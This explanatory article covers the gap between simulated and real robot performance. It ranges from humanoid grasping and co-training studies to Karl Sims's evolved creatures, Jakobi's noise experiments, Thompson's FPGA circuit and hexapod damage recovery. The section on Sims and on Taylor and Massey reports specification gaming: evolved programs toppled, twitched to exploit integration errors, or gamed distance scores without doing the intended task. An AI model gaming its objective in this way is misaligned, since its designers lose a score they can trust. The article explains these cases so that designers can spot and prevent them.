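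The robot did best on Ladder A, which was used for the original recording. It succeeded in seven out of ten attempts on Ladder C, compared with more than 95% in simulation for the same angle and rung spacing, which suggests that a gap remains between simulated and real performance. The robot took about 3.4 seconds per rung, compared with 3.2 for two people. Zhao and colleagues did not test vertical ladders. At the top of the ladder, the robot could change a light bulb or straighten a painting, but a person controlled its arms remotely.

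### Why handling objects transfers less easily

Nikita Rudin, who led the work on training ANYmal in minutes and now runs Flexion Robotics, says in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that walking is still far from solved. Handling objects adds several difficulties.

The first difficulty is contact. A walking robot mostly touches the floor, which doesn't move, but a hand moves whatever it touches, and each object has its own shape, weight and friction. He and Xu explain that contact forces change very quickly and depend on surface details too fine to be included in the files that describe objects to a simulator. A small error in these forces may only make a walking robot stumble, which it can correct with its next step, but the same error in a grasp can make a hand drop a cup.

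A sense of touch would help, but it is hard to simulate for the same reason. Some sensors avoid part of the problem by filming a soft pad from the inside as it deforms. Simulators can imitate these images, so engineers can reuse methods developed for cameras. He and Xu expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, though they found no controlled study of this.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A simulator can describe the position and orientation of a rigid box with six numbers, but for a shirt it must track hundreds or thousands of points and calculate how the fabric stretches, folds and rubs against itself. Small errors can change how the shirt folds.

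Using cameras introduces more errors when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot. Neither the movement-copying policies of Liao's and Gao's teams nor the first ANYmal walking policies used cameras. But a robot that fetches things has to find them, and lighting and backgrounds vary from room to room. Researchers have narrowed this part of the gap considerably. He and Xu review an experiment in which the simulator drew its images from detailed reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

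Finally, a policy that must work in any home needs varied practice, and detailed virtual rooms full of movable objects take much more work to build than simulated rough ground.

### A humanoid trained in 150,000 virtual scenes

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used automatically generated houses to provide this variety. It trained a G1 in more than 150,000 virtual scenes to walk up to an object and pick it up. An existing controller handled walking and balance. The new policy received camera images from the robot's head and wrist, and joint measurements. Ten times a second, it chose how fast to walk and turn, how high to hold the body, and how to move the waist, right arm and gripper.

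The team first wrote a program that performed the task using privileged information, such as the object's exact position. The program planned a path, walked the robot to the object, and then had it reach, descend, close the gripper and lift. The team recorded many runs of this program with different textures, lighting, camera positions and table heights, and trained the policy to imitate those runs.

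Imitation alone levelled off at a low success rate, however many recordings they added. The program had an exact record of which phase it was in, but the policy had to infer this from its camera images and joint readings, and extra recordings could not supply the missing information. The program also could not serve as a teacher that corrected the policy's mistakes, as the privileged teacher had done for ANYmal, because its corrections would have depended on the same hidden phase.

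The team therefore continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward only for completing the task. They put the simulated robot in the same starting situation eight times and let small random differences in its actions lead to different results. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of the eight attempts succeed. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the algorithm discards the group because there is no difference in reward to learn from. The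 method suits simulation because all eight attempts start from exactly the same state, and a real kitchen cannot be reset that precisely.

On the real G1, the single-object policy walked to its target and grasped it in 73.3% of trials, in rooms it had not seen before. Rayyan and colleagues used no real-world training data and made no adjustments for individual rooms. This is a strong result for transfer, but the task was only to reach and pick up one object, and a household robot that failed about one time in four would be too unreliable. The team has also begun training a policy that takes the name of an object as an instruction.

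### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Simulation can also supplement real data. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six tasks. A robot arm in a kitchen moved objects to a sink or cabinet and closed a cabinet door, with 50 human demonstrations per task. A humanoid at a table moved a cup, put a milk carton on a shelf and poured a ball into a bowl, with 20 demonstrations per task.

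The researchers added two kinds of simulated data. One came from collections made for other purposes, such as 72,000 demonstrations of 24 kitchen tasks. The other came from digital cousins, the team's name for new simulated scenes that roughly resembled the real tasks. Software turned a few dozen human demonstrations of each simulated task into thousands by cutting them into pieces, such as reaching for a cup, shifting the pieces to fit new object positions and joining them again.

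The policy learned to imitate both sources by minimising a weighted error:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ prevents the simulated data from swamping the real data. Suppose there are 3,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones, all equally long. Without weighting, real examples would make up under 2% of training. With $\alpha$ set to 0.9, they would make up 10%, and the policy would train on each real demonstration almost seven times as often as on each simulated one. Maddukuri and colleagues found that the choice of $\alpha$ was crucial.

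The policies succeeded in an average of 45.3% of trials with real data alone and 83.2% with both kinds of simulated data added. The paper calls this a 38% improvement, meaning 38 percentage points. The simulated scenes did not have to match reality closely.

This does not contradict the warning in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that mixing real data with data from a badly biased simulator must fail. That warning concerns reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm uses simulated outcomes to work out which actions work. Maddukuri's policies only imitated the actions in demonstrations, so an error in the simulated friction does little harm if reaching for the cup in the same way also works in reality.

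### The dispute over real and simulated data

Researchers disagree about how much general-purpose robots can learn from simulated data. Sergey Levine (2025), a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley, argues against relying on substitutes for real robot experience. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between real and simulated data. A robot can directly repeat the actions in its own recordings, but every hour of recording needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Simulated data costs almost nothing to extend, but its physics is only approximate.

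Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a confident wrong answer scores badly. Vedder thinks that robot models are still in the imitation stage and will remain unreliable if they stop there, because people cannot correct a robot by hand for every new task. He therefore proposes rebuilding real situations in a conventional physics simulator, improving the robot's policy there through reinforcement learning, and returning it to the real robot.

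Since Vedder also wants large-scale imitation first, the open question is whether simulated practice can provide the reliability that imitation lacks.

Some small experiments support Vedder. In one that He and Xu review, researchers scanned real scenes into a simulator, added real demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to train policies there. Across eight tasks, the policies beat ordinary imitation by more than 67 percentage points in robustness tests. Rayyan's team found that reinforcement learning in simulation overcame a limit that more demonstrations could not. Simulation also provides plenty of failures to learn from, and Ye and colleagues list recordings of failure and recovery among the data that robotics still lacks.

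Other results show how valuable real data is. He and Xu describe a grasping system that succeeded 70% of the time after training in simulation alone. Further training on 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%, removing more than two thirds of the failures. The result was comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000 real attempts, so simulation had replaced most of the real data.

The co-training study shows that simulated data can supplement real data, but not that it can replace real data. Its policies had only 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, so simulated data might help less if there were thousands. The study also does not show whether the same effort spent on more real demonstrations would have helped as much. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to spend equal budgets on real and simulated experience for a large model, then compare the results on real robots. Ye and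 colleagues find that early general-purpose robot models relied mainly on real-robot recordings, while recent ones increasingly mix these with simulation and videos of people.

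## Karl Sims's evolved virtual creatures

Engineers designed the bodies of the cube-turning hand, ANYmal, Swift and the humanoids before training began. In 1994 Karl Sims let an evolutionary algorithm design the body and the controller together. It produced simulated creatures, made of rectangular blocks, that swam, crawled, jumped and followed a light. Sims's four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows the best of them. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015) calls them the first and most influential creatures of their kind, and notes that many of their behaviours have become benchmarks.

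Sims worked at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, he recalls being the company's artist in residence, whose job was to show off the computer with simulations and graphics. His creatures addressed a problem in animation. An animator who sets the position of every limb controls each detail, but the motion may look physically impossible. Motion that a simulator calculates from forces looks right, but someone has to find forces that make the figure walk. Earlier researchers had used optimisation to find them for two-dimensional stick figures whose shape a person had chosen. Sims worked in three dimensions and searched for the shape as well as the forces.

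### How a genome grows into a body

A creature's genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes linked by one-way connections. Each node specifies a box's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches the box to its parent, and how far that joint can bend. Each connection specifies the next box's position on the parent's surface, its angle and its scale.

To grow a creature, the program starts at one node, called the root, and creates its box. It then follows each connection from that node, attaches the box it leads to, and continues from there. Several features of the graph let a short genome produce a complicated body:

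- If two connections lead to the same node, the creature gets two copies of that part.
- If a connection leads back to its own node, the program builds a chain of similar boxes. A number in the node, the recursive limit, sets the length of the chain.
- A connection can mirror whatever it attaches, which gives the creature matching left and right limbs.
- A connection can apply only at the end of a chain, which allows for a hand or the tip of a tail.

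Suppose a genome has just two nodes, a body segment and a leg segment. The body node connects to itself with a recursive limit of 3. It also connects twice to the leg node, the second time mirrored, and the leg node connects to itself with a limit of 2. The creature then has three body segments, each with two legs of two boxes:

$$3 + (3 \times 2 \times 2) = 15 \text{ boxes}$$

A single mutation that lengthens the leg node's box lengthens all twelve leg boxes. Another mutation that raises the body's limit to 4 adds a segment with its legs, bringing the total to 20 boxes. If the genome listed every box separately, lengthening the legs evenly would take twelve matching mutations.

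### A controller in every part

Each node also contains a second, smaller graph that describes a control circuit for its box. The circuit can include three kinds of sensor. Joint sensors measure angles, contact sensors register whether a face of the box is touching something, and light sensors give the direction of a light source.

The signals pass through neurons, each of which computes one of 23 functions from up to three inputs. Some add or compare signals, some store information over time, and some produce regular waves even when their inputs are constant. The controller therefore resembles a small computer program more than an ordinary neural network. Evolution sets the input weights, which stay fixed during the creature's life.

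The circuit's outputs become torques at the joint. Sims made the maximum torque proportional to the cross-sectional area of the larger of the two boxes that the joint connects. Doubling a creature's length, width and height therefore makes it four times as strong but eight times as heavy, so larger creatures are not automatically faster.

When the program copies a box, it also copies the box's circuit, so if a leg's circuit contains a wave generator, every leg gets its own. Legs often need to move at different times, so neurons can also receive signals from neighbouring boxes, and the genome can include a central group of neurons that the program creates only once. One evolved swimmer paddled with four similar flippers, each with a copy of the same circuit. Sims found such controllers hard to analyse and noted that some of their neurons might do nothing.

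### Selection and reproduction

Sims typically used a population of 300 creatures. Each run began with random genomes, and each generation went through the same steps:

1. The program grows a creature from each genome. It discards creatures with too many boxes and those whose boxes overlap and will not separate.
2. It simulates each creature for about ten seconds and computes its fitness. To save time, it stops a trial early if the creature is not moving or is doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.
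3. It keeps the best fifth, 60 creatures.
4. It fills the other 240 places with their offspring. The fitter a survivor is, the more offspring it has.

On average, the program produces 40% of the 240 new creatures by mutation alone, 30% by crossover and 30% by grafting. Mutation can alter a number such as a box's length, redirect a connection, or add a new node. Small changes are more likely than large ones, and Sims adjusted the mutation rate so that even a small genome received at least one change on average.

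In crossover, the program lines up the nodes of two parents, starts copying from the first parent and switches to the second at one or more points. In grafting, it copies the first parent and redirects one of its connections to a random node of the second. This can give the offspring a complete limb from the second parent, including its control circuit.

A run lasted 50 to 100 generations. With 300 creatures, 100 generations took about three hours on a Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors. At ten seconds per trial, such a run covered at most 83 hours of simulated movement. Rudin's team later simulated about ten times as much walking in under 20 minutes. According to Ray (2000), in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Sims said that the physics simulation was the hardest code to write and used more than 95% of the processor time.

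### What evolved

Sims used a different fitness function for each task:

| Task | Fitness | Examples of what evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Speed, with more weight on the end of the trial | Paddlers, tail-waggers, water snakes, creatures with one or many pairs of flippers |
| Walking | Horizontal speed | Shufflers, hoppers, inchworm-like crawlers, creatures that rocked forward by wagging a limb in the air |
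| Jumping | Greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part | A few kinds of simple jumper |
| Following a light | Average speed towards the light, over several trials with the light in different places | Swimmers with steering fins, swimmers that changed the angle of their paddles, walkers that turned towards the light |

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity and added a drag force on every moving surface. The end of each trial counted more toward the score, so a creature that pushed off once and then coasted scored poorly. To discourage swimming in circles, he measured the greatest distance each creature reached from its starting point.

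Within a run, the population tended to become uniform, because the offspring of one successful creature replaced the others. Separate runs often produced completely different solutions to the same task, so Sims carried out many runs and looked at the best creatures from each. He did not report how many runs produced nothing of interest, so his results don't show how reliably the method produced creatures like the famous ones. Some of the light-followers had blind spots and failed to turn when the light was in certain positions.

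He also moved creatures from one world to another. A water snake placed on land evolved further until it could crawl.

### Competing for a cube

In a companion experiment the same year, Sims made fitness depend on an opponent. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's fitness is

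$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the second creature's is $2 - f_1$. If the first ends up half a metre from the cube and the second one and a half metres away, they score 1.5 and 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it. If both touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more won.

Testing every creature in a population of 300 against every other would have taken 44,850 contests per generation. Pairing creatures at random would have taken only 150, but a weak creature could then score well by drawing a weaker opponent. Sims thought he got the most interesting results by testing every creature against the best one from the previous generation, which takes about 300 contests. He usually evolved two separate populations against each other.

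Some creatures fell or crawled onto the cube, and others covered it with their bodies. When one population evolved a successful strategy, the other sometimes evolved a counter, and in some runs the lead changed many times. In a final contest between the best creatures from different runs, the winner was a two-armed creature that knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a one-armed creature that used light sensors to follow the cube.

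Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, describes audiences cheering the winners and urging on the losers, even when they knew they were watching computer programs. But all except a few creatures made much the same movements whatever their opponent did. The strategies and counter-strategies arose mainly through selection over many generations. Sims thought that facing many more kinds of opponent might favour creatures that could adapt during a contest.

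### Falling instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised their makers. Sims is a co-author, and the collection describes what went wrong in his early runs.

When Sims first selected for average speed over the ground, the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Falling can score well in a short trial. If a rigid pole ten metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves five metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of half a metre per second without any joint movement.

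The simulated physics was correct here, since real poles fall over too. The fault was in the fitness function, which measured speed although Sims wanted walking. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

To keep creatures from gaining speed by toppling, Sims let each one collapse before its trial began. The program switched off joint torques and ground friction, then ran the simulation until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Friction supplies the sideways push that makes a toppling creature travel, so without it the centre of mass drops straight down and the creature gains no forward speed.

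Tall creatures could also win the contest for the cube by falling onto it. Sims again let the bodies collapse first. He also placed each creature behind an imaginary sloping plane that leaned away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. Some creatures still won by falling forward with outstretched arms, but height gave them less of an advantage. Krcah's evolved jumpers later gained height by falling in a similar way.

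### Energy from integration errors

Lehman and colleagues report that in the swimming runs, some creatures moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. This was a simulator exploit, a form of specification gaming that depends on an error in the simulated physics. Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way to advance a simulation in time. This method worked well for ordinary movements but added energy to fast ones, and the creatures used this energy to push against the water.

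A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let $x$ be its displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ a measure of how fast it oscillates. The Euler method computes both new values from the old ones, using a time step $h$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - h\omega^2 x_k$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which stays constant for a real spring without friction. Substituting the new values gives

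$$E_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_k - h\omega^2 x_k)^2 + \omega^2 (x_k + h v_k)^2\right]$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, the terms containing $x_k v_k$ cancel, which leaves

$$E_{k+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_k$$

The factor is greater than 1, so the energy grows at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With $\omega = 20$ per second and $h = 0.01$ seconds, $\omega^2 h^2$ is 0.04, so each step adds 4%. After one second, or 100 steps, the energy has grown by a factor of $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, and the swings are about seven times as wide. The table gives the growth for other values.

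| $\omega$ (per second) | Swings per second | Time step (seconds) | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 50 times |
| 40 | 6.4 | 0.01 | 2.8 million times |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.005 | 7.3 times |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 1.5 times |

Slow movements gain little energy, but the gain rises steeply with speed, which is why twitching was effective. Small parts are also easier to move back and forth quickly. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because a swimming creature is more complicated than a weight on a spring and loses some energy to drag. However, Sims's published system did contain springs, which pushed joints back when they bent too far.

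Smaller steps slow the growth but cannot stop it. *Harmonic motion*, a set of university lecture notes from IPPP, derives the same result for a pendulum and concludes that the Euler method must eventually fail at any step size.

Sims's published system used a more accurate integrator, a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which presumably fixed the problem. It calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. For the spring with $\omega = 20$ and $h = 0.01$, the closely related classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method changes the energy by less than 0.01% in a second. It also removes energy instead of adding it, so a creature cannot use the error to propel itself. The fourth-order methods in the oscillator tests in *Energy-superconvergent Explicit Runge–Kutta Time Discretizations* (2024) also removed energy.

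Another remedy takes much less computation. If the simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the errors largely cancel over each swing. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) compares this method, called semi-implicit Euler, with two others on a spring. The energy grew steadily with the ordinary Euler method, shrank steadily with a fully implicit version, and only fluctuated within limits with the semi-implicit one. Current robot simulators also use semi-implicit Euler. For example, it is the default in DART, according to the simulator's *Numerical Methods Primer*.

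### Creatures that threw themselves into the air

The jumping runs exposed a different error. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Hayles describes creatures that moved by hitting themselves with their paddles, and a related fault may have made this possible.

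In reality, neither trick could work. When one part of a body hits another, the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the blow cannot by itself move the body's centre of mass. A creature has to push against the ground to jump.

Sims corrected the collision code, but the exact change is not recorded. The published version checks for overlapping parts after each step and, if they overlap too deeply, goes back and takes a shorter step. It handles fast collisions with an instantaneous change of velocity and slow ones with spring forces.

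Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one. It also finds only errors that raise the score, so an error that made every creature a little slower could go unnoticed. Sims's page for the project links to *Virtual Creature Bloopers*, a collection of outtakes that shows some of the cheating. Soft robots evolved in another simulator later exploited errors in how it modelled contact with the ground.

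### Rebuilding the system on ordinary computers

Five years later, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on PCs with a commercial physics engine. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001), they report that a typical run with 300 creatures took four to eight hours on one machine. They replaced the boxes with round-ended cylinders, which made collisions easier to detect. They also let the neurons set a target angle for each joint instead of a torque, and useful movements then evolved much faster. Their creatures included snakes, swimmers that moved like corkscrews and a few crawlers.

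They had as much trouble with the fitness function as Sims did. When they rewarded the distance a swimmer covered, many populations evolved creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a stop. These did so much better than the random creatures of the first generations that their descendants soon took over, and few mutations led from a single push to continuous swimming. Sims's remedy of giving more weight to the end of the trial helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

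Other creatures began the trial folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried measuring the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. They concluded that almost any fitness function seemed to allow high scores without the intended behaviour. More detailed functions could rule out each trick, but Taylor and Massey had hoped to describe a behaviour in general terms and let evolution work out the rest.

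With time steps of 0.05 seconds, some creatures moved so violently that the commercial physics engine could no longer hold their joints together, and their parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings during each trial and stopped the trial if there were too many. They expected any evolutionary system to need such checks, because evolution would almost inevitably run into an engine's weak points. Thomas Ray, who looked at the creatures and chose which ones would reproduce, deliberately kept some whose parts flew apart, provided that they came back together.

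### Why the creatures were not robot designs

Sims could judge his creatures by how they looked on screen, because none of them had to work in the real world. He fixed the errors he noticed, but nobody compared the finished creatures with physical machines. The simulated water, for example, resisted moving surfaces but did not move. A real paddle moves the water, which changes the force on the next stroke and on the limbs behind it. A gait that evolved in Sims's water might therefore have been slow or useless in a real tank.

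In the interview with Bauman, the machine-learning engineer Alexander Mordvintsev says that someone watching the creatures in the mid-1990s might have thought agile robots would soon arrive. He says such robots are only now beginning to appear, and work on completely different principles. The humanoids of 2025 and 2026 have fixed bodies, and most learned by copying human movements.

Sims proposed restricting the genetic language to creatures that could be built as real robots, evolving them in simulation and then assembling the best ones. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack did this in 2000 with crawling robots that had 3D-printed bodies.

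## Evolved controllers on real robots, from simulated noise to a damaged hexapod

Unlike Sims, other researchers in the 1990s evolved controllers for existing robots, so they could run the best ones on real hardware. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors were hard to simulate.

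### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) quote this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* and test it in 30 evolutionary runs. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. They recorded how the real sensors and wheels responded, fitted equations to the measurements and built a simulator from them. They then evolved small neural networks in the simulator for two tasks: driving around an arena without hitting anything, and driving to a lamp.

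For each task, they compared three levels of random error, or noise, in the simulated sensors and motors: none, as much as they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. After five runs at each level, they scored the evolved controllers by eye. They gave one score, out of 10, for the quality of the behaviour in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

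| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Same as real robot | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Matched noise did best on every measure. But the results are averages of only five subjective scores, so two failures that the researchers traced to their causes are more informative.

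Without noise, a simulated robot reacts the same way every time. One controller took advantage of this by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which kept it circling the arena for the whole trial. It scored well even though its network did not respond to obstacles on one side. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit obstacles on that side.

The other failure came from too much noise. In one light-seeking controller, a sensor on each side of the robot drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too dimly for the network to register both at once. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings up together, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were too steady for this to happen, so the real robot jittered from side to side, hardly advanced, and sometimes backed into the wall.

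### Making everything else unreliable

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, explains why the extra noise had not made the controllers more robust. It was present in every trial, so a controller could count on it. Noise that is heavy in one trial and absent in the next gives evolution nothing to depend on. Jakobi turned this into a method for building what he called minimal simulations:

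1. Decide which interactions between the robot and its surroundings the behaviour needs, and model only those.
2. Change everything else in the simulation at random from trial to trial, so that a controller that relies on any of it will fail in some trials.
3. Also vary the modelled interactions slightly between trials, so that successful controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

The fitness function averages each controller's score over several trials, which favours controllers that succeed in all of them.

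Jakobi tested the method on a task that needs memory. A Khepera drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards that side when it reaches a T-junction. His program simulated only straight corridors, not the junction itself. The robot's infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, so they can't distinguish a T-shaped maze from a straight corridor almost anywhere in it. The program let the simulated robot drive down one corridor, then moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The only error was the wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a controller could succeed reliably only by ignoring them.

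He also varied the corridor width from 13 to 23 cm, the robot's starting angle and the light's position. He added errors to the wheel speeds that made the robot veer off a straight line. The whole simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Evolution found a good controller in about four hours, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months.

The real robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, so its true failure rate was probably below 5%. Twenty of those trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. In a second experiment, Jakobi again used a very simple simulation to evolve controllers, which steered a robot with a camera towards a triangle and not a square.

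OpenAI later used the same principle on a far larger scale when it trained its robot hand in randomly varied simulations. Jakobi's version requires more work from the designer, who has to work out in advance what the behaviour needs. Jakobi thought the hardest part was finding all the unrealistic features of a simulation, because many are side effects of the programming. A very crude simulation also needs so much variation that evolution may not produce a reliable controller.

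### A circuit that depended on its chip

Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but evolution can then exploit accidental features of the hardware. Adrian Thompson, who like Jakobi worked at the University of Sussex, showed this with an electronic circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. An evolutionary algorithm chose the 1,800 bits that set the wiring of 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

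This is easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured its output. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

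Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection, direct or indirect, to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed the output of one of them. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Engineers designing digital circuits treat such effects as a nuisance, and a typical circuit simulator would leave them out.

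The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved. But when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same model but did not test this in the paper.

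A candidate can therefore overfit to real hardware as well as to a simulator. Thompson's proposed remedy, which resembles Jakobi's, is to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that work on all of them score well.

### Learning which simulated behaviours to trust

Jakobi's method needs no real trials until the end, while Thompson had to test every candidate circuit on real hardware. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, combined simulation with a handful of real trials. They suspected that high scores in simulation often conflict with successful transfer.

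Their algorithm occasionally runs a controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulated version. It uses these measurements to build a model that estimates the difference for controllers it has not run on the robot, based on how closely their simulated behaviour resembles that of the tested controllers. Evolution then has two main objectives, a high score in simulation and a small estimated difference from reality.

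The algorithm doesn't add the two objectives together. It favours controllers that no other controller beats on both. Suppose three walking gaits have these invented results:

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Estimated difference from reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| B | 1.4 m | 0.2 m |
| C | 1.2 m | 0.6 m |

Gait B is better than C in both respects, so C is dropped. A and B both stay, because A goes further in simulation and B has a smaller estimated difference between simulation and reality. An engineer can then choose the fastest gait whose estimated difference is acceptably small.

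The team tried the method on a small wheeled robot and on a four-legged robot with eight motors. In both cases, the method found controllers that worked well in reality after only about ten experiments on the physical robot.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

Damage creates a new gap between simulation and reality, because the simulator still describes an intact robot. Robots usually diagnose the fault with sensors and then select a plan that engineers prepared for it. This requires extra sensors and fails if nobody foresaw the fault. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune, Mouret and a colleague developed an alternative for a hexapod, a six-legged robot. They prepared thousands of different gaits in simulation, from which the damaged robot could choose by trial and error.

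The hexapod has 18 motors. Each gait moves the joints back and forth once a second, and 36 numbers set the size and timing of these movements. Searching all 36 on a damaged robot would take far too long. The team therefore described each gait by six other numbers, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. They divided each share into five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), which gives

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

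possible combinations, or cells. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites looks for the fastest gait in each cell:

1. It simulates 400 random gaits for five seconds each and stores each one in the cell that matches its leg contacts. If two gaits land in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
2. It picks a stored gait at random, copies it and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
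3. It simulates the copy and finds its cell, which may not be the parent's.
4. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or holds a slower gait. Otherwise it discards the copy. Then it returns to step 2.

In Sims's runs, the descendants of one successful creature tended to take over the population. MAP-Elites prevents this because a gait competes only with others in its own cell. A slow but unusual gait can survive, and a mutation of it may be the best gait in another cell. The team ran 40 million simulations for each map, equivalent to more than six years of walking. This took two weeks on a 16-core computer, and each finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

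Lehman and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled a cell the researchers had expected to stay empty, the one for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The simulated robot had turned onto its back and was walking on its elbows, with its feet in the air. The gait broke no physical law and matched the cell's description exactly. It could be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

### How the robot recovers

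When the robot's speed drops, it starts testing gaits from the map. After each test, the program changes its predictions for similar gaits too. For a single test, the new prediction is approximately

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\big[r - P(\chi)\big]$$

where $P(x)$ is the speed of gait $x$ in simulation, $\chi$ is the tested gait and $r$ is its measured speed. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as their leg contacts diverge. It is 0.75 if one leg's share of time on the ground differs by 25 percentage points, and 0.39 if it differs by 50. This is a Gaussian process, the method that Swift's designers used to model perception errors. With several tests, a longer version of the formula allows for the overlap between them.

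The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + 0.05\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction. This term gives a small bonus to gaits unlike those already tested. Choosing tests in this way is called Bayesian optimisation. The search ends when the fastest measured gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed that the program still predicts for any gait in the map.

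The table uses invented speeds, in metres per second, to show how a robot that has lost its middle left leg recovers. Gaits A, B and C are so different that testing one barely changes the predictions for the others. A2 and B2 are close variants of A and B, with a similarity of 0.75.

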